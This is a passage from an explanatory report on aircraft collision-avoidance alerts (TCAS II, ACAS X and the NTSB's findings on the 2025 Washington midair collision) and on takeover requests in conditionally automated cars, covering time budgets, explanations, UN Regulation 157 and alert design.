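The BFU found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Pilots need to know beforehand whether to follow TCAS or the controller, because they have no time to decide when the instructions conflict. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (William Bramble, 2026) summarizes the FAA's current guidance that pilots should follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with the controller's instructions.

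Engineers also changed the software, and the current version can reverse its advisories in more cases where two aircraft are climbing or descending together, as they were at Überlingen. This gives some protection when one pilot does not comply, but a reversal takes time, and the other pilot must undo a manoeuvre already begun.

### ACAS X: a table computed in advance

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS II by hand and added special cases as problems appeared. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its decisions in precomputed tables. *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026) describes the method for ACAS Xu, the version for drones.

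Designers supply a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a set of penalties for outcomes such as a near collision or an unnecessary alert. A computer then calculates the expected penalty for each action in each situation, working backwards from the end of the encounter. The mathematical framework, a partially observable Markov decision process, is in the same family as the one Winder and Kuchar used and allows for uncertainty about the current situation.

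Suppose an alert carries a penalty of 10 units and a near collision a penalty of 1,000 (the numbers are invented). An airliner is flying level while another aircraft climbs towards its altitude. The other aircraft may level off safely below or keep climbing.

At 20 seconds before closest approach, the airliner's system will know which has happened:

- If the other aircraft has levelled off, staying silent costs 1 unit, for a 0.1% chance of a near collision.
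- If it is still climbing, alerting costs 30 units, which is 10 for the alert and 20 for the 2% chance that a near collision happens anyway. Staying silent would cost far more.

At 30 seconds, the system must choose whether to alert before it is clear whether the other aircraft will level off. Alerting then carries a penalty of 15 units, because an early manoeuvre leaves only a 0.5% chance of a near collision. If the other aircraft is 80% likely to level off, the penalty for waiting is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 6.8 units, so the system should wait. If that likelihood is 40%, the penalty for waiting rises to 18.4 units and the system should alert.

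TCAS II has a hand-written rule that can delay a resolution advisory for an aircraft in level flight to see whether the other aircraft levels off. In ACAS X, the delay follows from the probabilities and costs. In flight, its computer estimates the current situation every second and looks up the action with the lowest expected cost.

The result is only as good as the model and the penalties used to compute it. ACAS Xu's advice may also not be the best overall, because it uses separate tables for vertical and horizontal manoeuvres. A combined table would have been too large to compute.

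ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, changes little for pilots. Caleb Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explains that it gives the same two kinds of advisory as TCAS II. Pilots still look for traffic after one and obey the other, and they see no more of the calculation than before. Stroeve and colleagues cite simulations in which differences between pilots' responses mattered more than the difference between TCAS II and ACAS Xa. Improving pilot training may therefore help more than improving the calculation.

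### Headings to avoid, or a route to follow

Drone pilots can get help before a resolution advisory, while there is still time to choose a manoeuvre. ACAS Xu marks the headings they should avoid with yellow bands around a compass, and they choose from the remaining headings.

Stroeve and colleagues compared this display with one that recommends a route. The second display showed the drone's suggested path around the other aircraft, that aircraft's path, and how far apart they would pass. Nine professional remote pilots watched videos of both displays. In each encounter, two drones were on course to collide, with paths crossing at either 90 or 45 degrees.

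Eight of the nine pilots preferred the route, and the other had no preference. They also rated the route system as more competent, more trustworthy and less risky. Pilots mostly understood how each system had arrived at its guidance, but many were unsure how the bands would get them safely past the other drone. In the SAT model's terms, the bands didn't show the projected outcome.

The videos made this problem worse. A simulated pilot repeatedly turned towards the nearest edge of the yellow bands, then turned back when they receded. In the 45-degree encounter, it ended up flying alongside the other drone without getting past. Several of the real pilots said they would have turned right at the start and passed behind.

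The preference is therefore weak evidence that instructions are better than a display of headings to avoid. The route system also had data on where both drones were meant to go, which ACAS Xu lacked, and it had calculated a better manoeuvre. A fairer test would calculate one solution, show it as bands to some pilots and as a route to others, and have both groups do the flying themselves.

Both displays also suit situations where pilots have much more time than TCAS II gives them. The bands appeared about 100 seconds before the drones would have collided, and the route appeared at least 160 seconds before. In earlier simulations with ACAS Xu, pilots took about 17 seconds on average to respond, including time to talk to a controller. A low-altitude TCAS II resolution advisory comes only 15 seconds before closest approach. TCAS II also marks vertical speeds to avoid on its display, but it adds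 a spoken command, so the pilot does not have to choose a maneuver.

### The collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, a regional jet operating as American Airlines flight 5342 collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter just before landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, blamed failures in airspace design, oversight and risk management, including a helicopter route that ran directly beneath the path of landing airliners.

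The alerts were a last defence against those failures. Jennifer Homendy, the board's chairwoman, gave Congress the full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. It can be used to compare the real alerts with those that investigators simulated afterwards.

| Seconds before collision | Real or simulated | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 120 | Real | The controller tells the helicopter's crew about the jet |
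| 59 | Simulated | First alert in the jet from a system using ADS-B In |
| 48 | Simulated | Alert on the helicopter pilots' tablets |
| 35 | Simulated | Second ADS-B In alert in the jet |
| About 27 | Simulated | Traffic advisory in the jet from ACAS Xa |
| About 21 | Real | A conflict alert is audible in the control tower |
| About 20 | Real | The controller asks the helicopter's crew if they can see the jet |
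| 19 | Real | TCAS II traffic advisory in the jet |
| 1 | Real | The jet's pilots pull back on the controls |

TCAS II worked as designed. The traffic advisory sounded 19.2 seconds before impact, close to the 20-second threshold for that altitude, when the helicopter was 1.05 nautical miles away. The jet got no resolution advisory because it was only about 450 feet up, and the system does not issue them below 900 feet during a descent or below 1,100 feet during a climb.

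The traffic advisory's spoken alert gave no location, so the pilots had to look at a display and then search outside. The captain was turning to line up with the runway, and the first officer was monitoring the approach and probably watching another aircraft take off. For the next 9 seconds, city lights surrounded the helicopter and it hardly appeared to move, so even a pilot who looked in the right direction would probably have missed it.

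The airline also told pilots in its manual not to manoeuvre based on a traffic advisory alone. A traffic advisory does not specify a safe direction, and a pilot who guesses could turn a near miss into a collision. At low altitude, though, a traffic advisory was the only alert available, so under this rule the crew had to find an aircraft they probably could not see.

The absence of a resolution advisory may also have misled them. Bramble reports that investigators asked five of the airline's pilots about the altitude limits, and only one correctly stated the limit that applied here. A pilot who did not know this limit could take the lack of an advisory as a sign that the danger had not increased. As with the stall warning on Air France flight 447, the lack of an alert no longer meant that the aircraft was safe.

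The jet's crew might have had no alert if the helicopter's transponder had stayed in the older Mode C. TCAS II treats aircraft replying in Mode C as on the ground if they are less than 360 feet up, so that it ignores parked aircraft. The collision happened at about 278 feet. The helicopter's crew had switched to the newer Mode S about 8 minutes earlier, contrary to Army procedure.

### A prompt response to the tower's alert

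Less than 2 seconds after the conflict alert was audible on the recording, the controller asked the helicopter's crew whether they could see the jet. Three seconds later, he told them to pass behind it. The crew did not hear most of that instruction because someone in the helicopter had briefly pressed a transmit button. They replied that they had an aircraft in sight, but several were visible and they had probably identified the wrong one.

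Under FAA rules, the controller should have given both crews a safety alert with the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, a manoeuvre to avoid it. Homendy attributes the controller's question about whether a pilot could see the jet partly to workload. The controller was handling 12 aircraft, and asking that question takes less thought than working out positions and a manoeuvre.

In the US study of conflict alerts, controllers did not seem to ignore true alerts even where false ones were common. This controller also responded promptly to his alert, but that was not enough. The alert identified a conflict, and he had to devise the solution himself. His messages may even have reassured the jet's pilots, who could hear him approve the helicopter's request to keep its distance by sight but could not hear the helicopter's crew.

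### Would 59 seconds have been enough?

Most aircraft in busy US airspace have to broadcast their position using ADS-B Out. ADS-B In receives those broadcasts. In the simulation, the jet's crew first heard "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" 40 seconds before the real advisory. From that message, they would have known where to look without checking a display.

A receiver in the jet would have helped only if the helicopter had been broadcasting or a ground station had relayed the helicopter's radar position. The helicopter was not broadcasting, apparently because of incorrect transponder settings that had gone unnoticed since 2023.

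The crew would still have had to find the helicopter among the lights, or recognise the danger from a display and ask the controller for help. They could have done that in 59 seconds but had little chance in 19. The NTSB concluded only that better information could have enabled them to act earlier.

When investigators simulated the accident scenario with ACAS Xa able to issue resolution advisories (instructions to pilots) down to 300 feet, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%. With its present altitude limits, ACAS Xa would have given a traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier but still no resolution advisory.

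The limit exists to prevent unnecessary instructions on ordinary approaches, and the simulation does not show how many of these a lower limit would cause. Between October 2021 and December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. Almost all of those encounters ended safely, and an instruction to climb during a landing disrupts other traffic. The NTSB thinks ACAS Xa's better calculations may allow a lower limit with fewer nuisance alerts, but it asked the FAA to study whether that is feasible before requiring it.

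The helicopter's pilots carried tablets that could show traffic and alert them to it, but they probably strapped the tablets to their thighs, below their normal line of sight. The alert sound did not play through their helmets, so engine noise would have drowned it out. In simulation, a version of ACAS X for helicopters cut the risk of a collision by more than half. Its display was among the normal instruments, and its sound played through the intercom.

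### What the NTSB recommended, and where the law stands

The NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Those on cockpit alerts include:

- adding the other aircraft's direction, distance, relative altitude and vertical movement to the spoken traffic advisory;
- showing which way other aircraft are heading on the traffic display;
- requiring ADS-B In, with alerts the crew can hear, wherever aircraft must have ADS-B Out;
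- fitting ACAS X to new and existing aircraft that now have to carry TCAS;
- studying lower altitude limits for advisories, and requiring them if they prove safe.

The FAA no longer lets controllers rely solely on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, according to KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*. It has been slower to act on equipment. In September 2026, *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the NTSB had rejected 11 of the FAA's 33 DCA safety responses. The FAA had not indicated whether it would pursue a rule requiring ADS-B In.

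Congress has been trying to impose one. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, but it failed in the House by one vote after the Pentagon withdrew its support (CBS News, *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*). The House then passed a different bill, the ALERT Act.

On 17 November 2026, leaders from both chambers of Congress announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft that already need ADS-B Out. UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026), citing the aviation site AeroTime, gives the ROTOR Act's deadline as the end of 2031 and lists cheaper options for light private aircraft, such as portable receivers.

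The ADS-B In requirement was not yet law in early December 2026. Lawmakers had not settled the provisions for military aircraft, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*, and the Army had postponed its plan to resume training flights near DCA. If the bill passes, ADS-B In would give pilots earlier and clearer information about traffic, but it would not by itself remove the altitude limit on instructions to climb or descend.

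## How and when should a car ask its driver to take over?

Pilots are usually already flying or monitoring the aircraft when they get a collision alert, but drivers may be watching a film when they have to take over. Conditional automation (Level 3) lets a driver look away from the road in certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, but the driver has to resume driving when the car issues a takeover request. At Level 2, the car also steers and brakes, but the driver stays responsible and has to keep watching the road.

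Takeover requests are a normal part of driving such a car. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) lists bad weather, road works, tunnels, merging lanes and night-time among the conditions that current traffic-jam systems cannot handle.

### From the request to stable control

Suppose a driver is reading on a phone while the car travels at 120 km/h. The software detects a blocked lane 233 metres ahead, which is 7 seconds away at that speed. A takeover has six steps:

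1. **Request.** The car gives an alert, and may also start to slow down.
2. **Eyes to the road.** The driver looks up from the phone.
3. **Hands to the wheel.** The driver puts the phone down, takes the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals.
4. **Understanding.** The driver sees that the lane is blocked and checks whether the next one is free.
5. **First action.** The driver deliberately steers or brakes.
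6. **Stable control.** The driver gets past the obstacle and settles at a steady speed in the new lane.

The steps can overlap, and a driver may act before understanding what is wrong.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles about this sequence. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate action. Researchers usually measure to the moment when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. Others measure to when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button, so two experiments can report different takeover times for the same behaviour.

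Under either definition, the measured time ends before the takeover is complete. If the driver in the example first steers after 2.9 seconds, the car has covered about 97 metres and the driver has 4.1 seconds left to get around the obstacle.

### Why fast hands do not mean a safe takeover

Drivers seem to put their hands on the wheel mostly by reflex. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time this took hardly changed between easy and difficult situations. The time drivers take to act deliberately does change. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.6 seconds to do so in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic. A designer who measured only how fast drivers grabbed the wheel would miss that difference.

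Drivers are also still catching up with the scene long after they have taken the wheel. Bazilinskyy and colleagues describe an on-road study in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to look at the road ahead as much as they do in ordinary driving. At 120 km/h, a car travels 500 metres in that time. A driver with a 7-second time budget would pass the obstacle well before the 15 seconds were up.

A very fast takeover can be a bad sign. In 2013, Gold and colleagues gave drivers travelling at 120 km/h either 5 or 7 seconds to take over. Drivers with less time acted sooner, after an average of 2.1 seconds rather than 2.9. But Liang and colleagues warn that drivers tend to overreact when time is short, which can cause an accident.

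Researchers therefore also measure how well people drive after taking over. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), for example, combines drivers' ratings of risk and time pressure with their hardest braking, largest steering movement and how close in time they came to a collision. These measures can conflict. A driver who brakes as hard as possible stays well clear of the obstacle, but the car behind may not be able to stop.

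### How long drivers need

Many experiments since Gold's have used a 7-second time budget, but Gold and colleagues found that drivers had low situation awareness even with that much time. Eriksson and Stanton studied unhurried transitions in 2017 and reported that 7 seconds may not be enough for most drivers in real takeovers. They also found that takeover times are skewed, with some drivers taking much longer than average.

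A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covered 129 studies. According to Liang and colleagues, the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but means from different studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and when they were not holding a device. Age had no consistent effect.

An average like this can hide the drivers most at risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of 100 drivers take 2 seconds to respond and the other 10 take 9.2 seconds. The average is 2.72 seconds, well under a 7-second budget, but 10 drivers would reach the obstacle before responding.

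Real takeovers can be faster than those in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases that four manufacturers reported. Many of those drivers were probably test drivers who were already watching the road, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly a commuter reading a phone would take over. Practice may also explain part of the difference, since Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite studies in which drivers took over faster after several rides.

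The table shows the results of experiments that varied the time budget. Liang et al. compiled the figures from studies by Gold et al., Shahini et al., Wu et al., and Huang and Pitts. The fourth column is the budget minus the takeover time.

| Experiment | Time budgets (seconds) | Mean takeover time (seconds) | Time left after the first action (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, 120 km/h | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 | 2.90, 4.11 |
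| Huang and Pitts, 97 km/h | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 | 2.25, 5.21 |
| Shahini, 64 km/h | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | 2.95, 5.55, 7.40 |
| Wu, 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | 0.93, 4.02, 7.53, 11.92 |

Drivers given more time to take over waited only slightly longer before acting. In Wu's experiment, raising the time budget from 3 to 15 seconds added about 1 second to the takeover time and 11 seconds to the time left afterward. A longer budget therefore mainly gives drivers more time to correct and complete what they have started.

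### A time budget for each driver

Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed budget can suit everyone. They propose that the car should predict how long the driver will need and add a margin, which they call the takeover buffer:

Time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

Suppose one driver is watching the road and needs 2 seconds to act, while another is absorbed in a book and needs 6. If the car added a 4-second buffer to each driver's time, it would warn the first driver 6 seconds ahead and the second 10. A fixed 7-second warning would leave the first driver 5 seconds after acting and the second only 1.

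The buffer in this example comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues, who tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds. Four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within their limit. Liang and colleagues compared ten studies and found an average buffer of 6 seconds and an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

That estimate depends heavily on which budgets researchers tested. Six of the ten studies recommended the longest budget they tested, and two tested only one. Such studies cannot show whether a longer budget would have been better. Excluding Wu's 15-second budget also lowers the average buffer considerably, to about 5.3 seconds.

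Liang and colleagues expect the outcome to follow an inverted U as drivers get more time to take over. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. More time helps until drivers have as much as they can use. After that, the outcome slowly gets worse, because an early request is inefficient and may seem like a false alarm.

The first half of this curve has good support, but the second half is less certain. Liang and colleagues have not yet tested the curve. They count drivers' comfort as part of the outcome and expect safety to remain high beyond the peak. Preferences also differ widely. Wan and Wu tested time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable, while older drivers in a study by Yin and Pan preferred 45 seconds to 15.

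Liang (2026) points out in her thesis, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, that a long time budget is riskiest when the driver cannot see the problem. A driver who looks up at an empty road may go back to reading, unless the request gives a reason such as "Tunnel in 1 kilometre".

The car also has to predict takeover time before the driver responds. Liang trained machine-learning models on data from a simulator experiment. Drivers' own sense of their spare mental capacity was a useful predictor, while detailed driver profiles added little. A car cannot observe that sense directly, so it would have to ask the driver or estimate it from sensors. Liang and colleagues note in their review that poor light can disrupt cameras and movement can disrupt wearable sensors.

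Even a perfect prediction cannot help if the car detects the problem too late. To give the driver 10 seconds' warning at 120 km/h, the car must detect the problem 333 metres ahead, and 15 seconds' warning requires 500 metres. Detecting a problem that early is easy for a motorway exit on a map, but much harder for a load that has just fallen off a lorry.

Slowing down gives the driver more time. If the car in the first example brakes gently at 2 m/s² from the moment of the request, it takes 10 seconds instead of 7 to reach the obstacle. It also arrives at 48 km/h instead of 120, which makes any mistake by the driver less dangerous.

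### One request or several

When the need for a takeover is predictable well in advance, the car can prepare the driver in stages. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) reports a simulator experiment in which 32 drivers had to take over before a freeway exit. The requests came either in a single stage or in three stages that gave information, then a warning and finally a command.

With three stages, drivers looked at the road sooner, responded faster and needed less time to prepare. They were also more aware of their surroundings before taking over, trusted the system more and reported less mental workload. The benefit was largest for women and for drivers who waited for the command before they began to respond.

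The benefit to late responders is encouraging because they would otherwise have the least time to prepare. The early stages apparently helped these drivers even without prompting them to take over. By the time the command came, they may already have known where they were and what they needed to do.

A staged request can help by dividing the message into parts and by giving the driver earlier notice. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare it with a single request that arrives at the same time as the first stage. If both worked equally well, designers could use a single early request instead of stages.

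The result also applies to planned takeovers, where there is time for three messages. A driver who has 7 seconds to avoid an obstacle cannot spend several of them waiting for a command, so the first message has to make clear that the driver must act now.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues used both urgent and non-urgent takeover requests on real roads. Eight professional driving assessors sat in the back of a car at a dummy steering wheel, behind a wall that hid the real driver. When the car entered a traffic jam, they could switch on what seemed to be automated driving. The screen was orange for a non-urgent request and red when they should take over immediately. Before a tunnel, the orange screen came first and turned red if the assessor did not respond.

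The assessors, who described their thoughts aloud, wanted to understand why the car had made a request. They generally kept watching the traffic even though they were allowed to look away. All eight were experts and their rides were short, so ordinary commuters might behave differently after months without a problem. Still, the assessors' wish for a reason raises the question of how much the car should explain.

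### What explanations add during a handover

Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, compared take-over requests with four levels of detail. They showed 225 people an online video of an automated car approaching road works. One group got no request. The others saw one of four displays 11 seconds before the video ended, with or without a spoken message.

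Afterwards, participants answered four questions about the scene: how many people were at the road works, what the speed limit was, whether the car had overtaken a lorry, and what colour the car in front was. The table shows the average number of correct answers.

| What the request showed | Display only | Display and voice |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 1.72 | Not tested |
| That the driver must take over, with a countdown | 1.16 | 1.12 |
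| The same, plus the reason | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Data such as distance, nearby vehicles and the speed limit | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| Similar data, with important objects highlighted on the road | 1.72 | 1.84 |

People who saw only a warning, or a warning with a reason, seemed to know less about the scene than people who got no takeover request, although this difference was not statistically reliable. People who saw more detailed displays knew, at best, about as much as those who got no request.

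Even that benefit may partly be an artefact of the test. Of the 25 people who saw the display with data, 16 knew the speed limit, compared with two of the 25 who saw only a warning and its reason. But the display showed the limit, so their answers are not evidence that they understood the road any better.

People who received no request gave the car an average of 2.4 out of 5 for warning them sufficiently, while the other groups' averages were between 3.6 and 4.3. Ratings did not reliably differ between the levels of detail. Colley and colleagues conclude that it is enough to tell drivers that they need to take over.

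They also argue more generally that handovers tend to happen where the system's information is incomplete, so a detailed display may be wrong just when the driver needs it. A car that could detect and display everything relevant could probably drive through the road works itself. This argument is strongest for unexpected problems. At a planned exit, the car may know exactly where the road goes and still have to hand over because its system works only on motorways.

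However, the participants did not take over any driving. They watched a screen, and the researchers had told them to follow the whole journey attentively, so the result is weak evidence about a driver who looks up from a phone and has to steer. With only 25 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed moderate differences between displays.

*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) is a dataset from a simulator study that measured how 64 people drove. It compares a basic display with one that added explanations, in both planned and unplanned takeovers. The explanations did not significantly shorten takeover time in either case, but drivers who had them steered more steadily afterwards, with 58% less variation in steering angle and 46% less in sideways speed.

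This fits the time-budget experiments, where extra time hardly changed the first action but gave drivers longer to complete the manoeuvre. An explanation may similarly help a driver choose a better action without making them act sooner. Measuring takeover time alone would not show that benefit of the display.

The study covered the periods before, during and after the takeover, so drivers may have learned what they needed before the request came. If so, the result supports explaining early more than it supports adding text to an urgent request. Colley and colleagues describe an experiment by Yang and colleagues that also supports explaining early. A strip of lights showed drivers hazards and the car's intended manoeuvres while the automation was still driving. Those drivers later took over better than drivers who got only a request.

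Explaining a takeover request can also delay the driver's response. Colley and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Walch and colleagues added the alert "Fog" to explain a takeover. Drivers felt more comfortable but took longer to take over. The added comfort is worth the delay if the fog is a kilometre away, but not if there is a stationary car in it.

A car can also warn that it may soon need help, before it is certain. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, tested this kind of early alert in an online simulation with 60 people. Participants felt better prepared and understood the reason for the takeover request better when the car communicated its uncertainty beforehand. Factors such as fatigue and stress also affected them less. Deeply distracted people still found it hard to switch tasks,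 although the early alert helped a little.

These were mostly people's own ratings. The early alert gave drivers extra notice as well as information about uncertainty, so an alert such as "Get ready" at the same moment might have worked just as well. On real roads, the car would handle many uncertain situations without the driver's help, so drivers could learn to ignore these alerts, like the amber ones in the earlier example.

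### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads. The first version limited them to 60 km/h. The current version allows up to 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself when the driver does not respond. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and UN treaty records list 57 parties to it.

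The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand, and classifies the events that lead to one by whether they are known in advance. A motorway exit is a planned event, while road works, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry are unplanned events.

When the car asks the driver to take over, it must immediately switch off whatever the driver was watching or doing on its built-in screens. The driver may still be distracted by a phone or a book. The car must also control the wipers, lights and demisters that the driver will need, and the request must not endanger anyone.

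Carmakers can make a takeover request more urgent if the driver does not respond. Bazilinskyy and colleagues based the rules for their requests on Regulation 157 and loosely modelled their orange and red screens on the commercial systems Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot and BMW Personal Pilot.

If the driver still does not take over, the car has to carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic procedure for reducing the danger to its occupants and other road users. It also does this after a severe failure. The car may stop on the hard shoulder, beside the road, in the slowest lane or in its own lane.

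The car may change lanes during this manoeuvre only if doing so reduces the risk. It normally has to wait at least 3 seconds after starting the manoeuvre, but it can change lanes sooner if, for example, the hard shoulder is about to end or it can do so as safely as in normal driving. It must use its indicators during the lane change and its hazard lights afterwards. In an ordinary lane change, the car must not force an approaching driver to brake harder than 3 m/s². In a minimum risk manoeuvre, the limit is 3.7 m/s², because getting out of the way may justify some inconvenience to others.

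These rules change what a time budget means. Many experiments treat the end of the budget as the moment of a crash. Under Regulation 157, the car must keep managing the situation after it asks the driver to take over, and must avoid any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. In the first example, a car at 120 km/h could stop within 233 metres by braking at about 2.4 m/s². The regulation treats a collision as imminent only if avoiding it takes braking of at least 5 m/s², and the car then performs an emergency manoeuvre. When the car detects an obstacle 233 metres away, the budget is closer to the time the driver has before the car handles the obstacle itself.

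That makes a driver's slow response less dangerous, but a car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle for everyone behind it. Like any alert, the manoeuvre gives no protection if the software fails to detect the blocked lane.

Regulation has not guaranteed demand for these systems. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that some manufacturers have paused their Level 3 systems because few customers wanted them, the hardware was expensive and the systems worked in too few conditions. Frequent takeover requests probably also made them less attractive, since drivers gain little from being allowed to look away if they are often interrupted.

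### Newer rules

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems. A driver using one of these systems remains responsible and has to keep watching. The regulation entered into force in September 2024.

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. The rules do not cover driver assistance systems, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. Countries adopted the same requirements under two international agreements because the United States, China and Canada do not belong to the one whose members recognise each other's approvals. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists the new UN regulation as number 185.

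Manufacturers will have to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, record safety data and monitor how vehicles perform once they are on the road. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human. WAM expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, but an official of the UN working party behind them told AFP he expected that to happen in January 2027.

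China is also preparing a mandatory national standard for Level 3 systems and for Level 4 systems, which do not rely on a driver to take over. The standard was awaiting approval in June 2026, according to *联合国自动驾驶全球技术法规正式获批发布 我国牵头制定并同步推进强制性国标* (刘, 2026). To prevent misuse, it goes further than the global rules in training and informing users. China conditionally approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025.

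The UN forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they apply to automated vehicles, including those without a steering wheel or pedals. Nobody in such a vehicle can respond to a takeover request, so it has to come to a safe stop by itself whenever it cannot continue.

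## What should an alert say, and what if many arrive at once?

"Tunnel in 1 kilometre" gives the driver a reason to take over, "Brake" gives an order, and a chime gives neither. Which works best depends on what the person can already see, how much time there is, and how much the system knows. If a cyclist is about to cross from the left, a car could alert its driver in four ways:

| Alert | What the driver still has to work out | When it suits |
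|---|---|---|
| Bare tone | What is wrong, where it is and what to do | The driver is already watching, or the tone has only one possible meaning |
| Named hazard: "Cyclist" | Where it is and what to do | Different hazards need different responses, and there is time to look |
| Direction: "Left" | What it is and what to do | The driver will recognise the hazard on seeing it |
| Instruction: "Brake" | Nothing, if the instruction is right | There are only seconds to act, and the system can reliably choose the response |

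Designers can combine these. "Cyclist, left" takes about a second to say, and the driver then knows both where to look and what to look for.

### Naming the cause of a problem

In *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024) tested how much a drone should explain when it asks for help. They showed 400 people online videos of simulated drones getting into trouble. Each video ended with a 10-second takeover request, after which people had 7 seconds to choose one of six responses, such as going up, turning left or landing at once.

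People who heard only beeps chose correctly 48.7% of the time. The rate was 51.3% when the display also highlighted the relevant sensor readings, and 57.3% when a voice stated the problem as well. In one scenario, a drone was struggling in strong wind with a mountain ahead. A person who saw only the camera picture might have flown higher to clear the mountain, into even stronger wind. The voice said that the drone was very high and in strong wind, which suggested going down.

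Naming the cause sometimes led people to the wrong response. In five of the 20 scenarios, the drone had a damaged propeller or camera and an obstacle in its path. Many people chose to land immediately, although an icon showed that landing there was impossible. The request had not highlighted that icon because it was unrelated to the cause. An alert that names a problem should therefore also mention anything that rules out the obvious solution.

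The researchers excluded these five scenarios, and two with confusing landing options, from their main statistical tests, so the benefit they report applies to problems that people could solve once they had noticed the cause.

They also compared full sentences with fragments such as "Strong wind! High altitude!" The fragments took 2.1 seconds to say instead of 3.2, but people who heard them were neither faster nor more accurate. But the researchers started timing only when the 10-second request had ended, so the results could not reflect the 1.1 seconds saved. For a driver with 4 seconds to act, that saving would be more than a quarter of the available time.

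### When something interrupts the driver

A specific alert might make it harder for people to respond if they are interrupted after preparing to act. In earlier laboratory research, people who prepared for one task and then had to switch to another found it harder to return to the first, especially if the original cue had been clear. A driver who prepares to change lanes after a specific alert and then gets a phone call might be worse off than one who heard only a general alarm.

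*The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (Berger, Damm and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 45 people who watched videos of a self-driving car. A coloured cue signalled that a task was coming, and some cues also showed whether it would be a change of lane or of speed. A sign then gave the new lane or speed, and participants pressed one of two buttons. In half the trials, they first had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word, to simulate a distraction such as a phone call.

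The specific cue kept most of its advantage. The table gives average response times in milliseconds, worked out from the averages in the paper.

| | Specific cue | General cue | Advantage of the specific cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 585 | 635 | 50 |
| After an interruption | 586 | 623 | 37 |

People with the specific cue responded about as fast after an interruption as without one. The gap between them and people with the general cue narrowed mainly because the general-cue group became faster. Even so, further modelling by Berger and colleagues suggests that the interruption disrupted preparation after a specific cue, and they recommend that cars block incoming calls during a takeover request.

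A simpler reason to block them is that the advantage shrank by only 13 milliseconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels less than half a metre. Participants took about 0.77 seconds to respond to the string of letters, and the car would cover 26 metres in that time. They were also pressing buttons in a laboratory, with a cue on every trial, so the exact times are weak evidence about real takeovers.

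### Sound, sight and touch

People can notice a light only if it is within view. A sound can reach them when they are looking away, and so can a vibration if they are touching the seat, wheel or wristband that vibrates. But engine noise can drown out a sound, deaf people may not hear it, and drivers may switch it off if it annoys them. A spoken message is also gone once it finishes, whereas text stays on the screen. Designers therefore often use sound or vibration to get a person's attention and a display to give the details.

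*Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* compared visual icons with vibrations in the driver's seat. Forty people in a simulator had to steer around road works at 60 mph (97 km/h).

| Signal | First reaction (seconds) | Start of steering (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Icon | 1.61 | 2.50 |
| Vibration | 1.65 | 2.55 |
| Icon and vibration | 1.38 | 2.13 |

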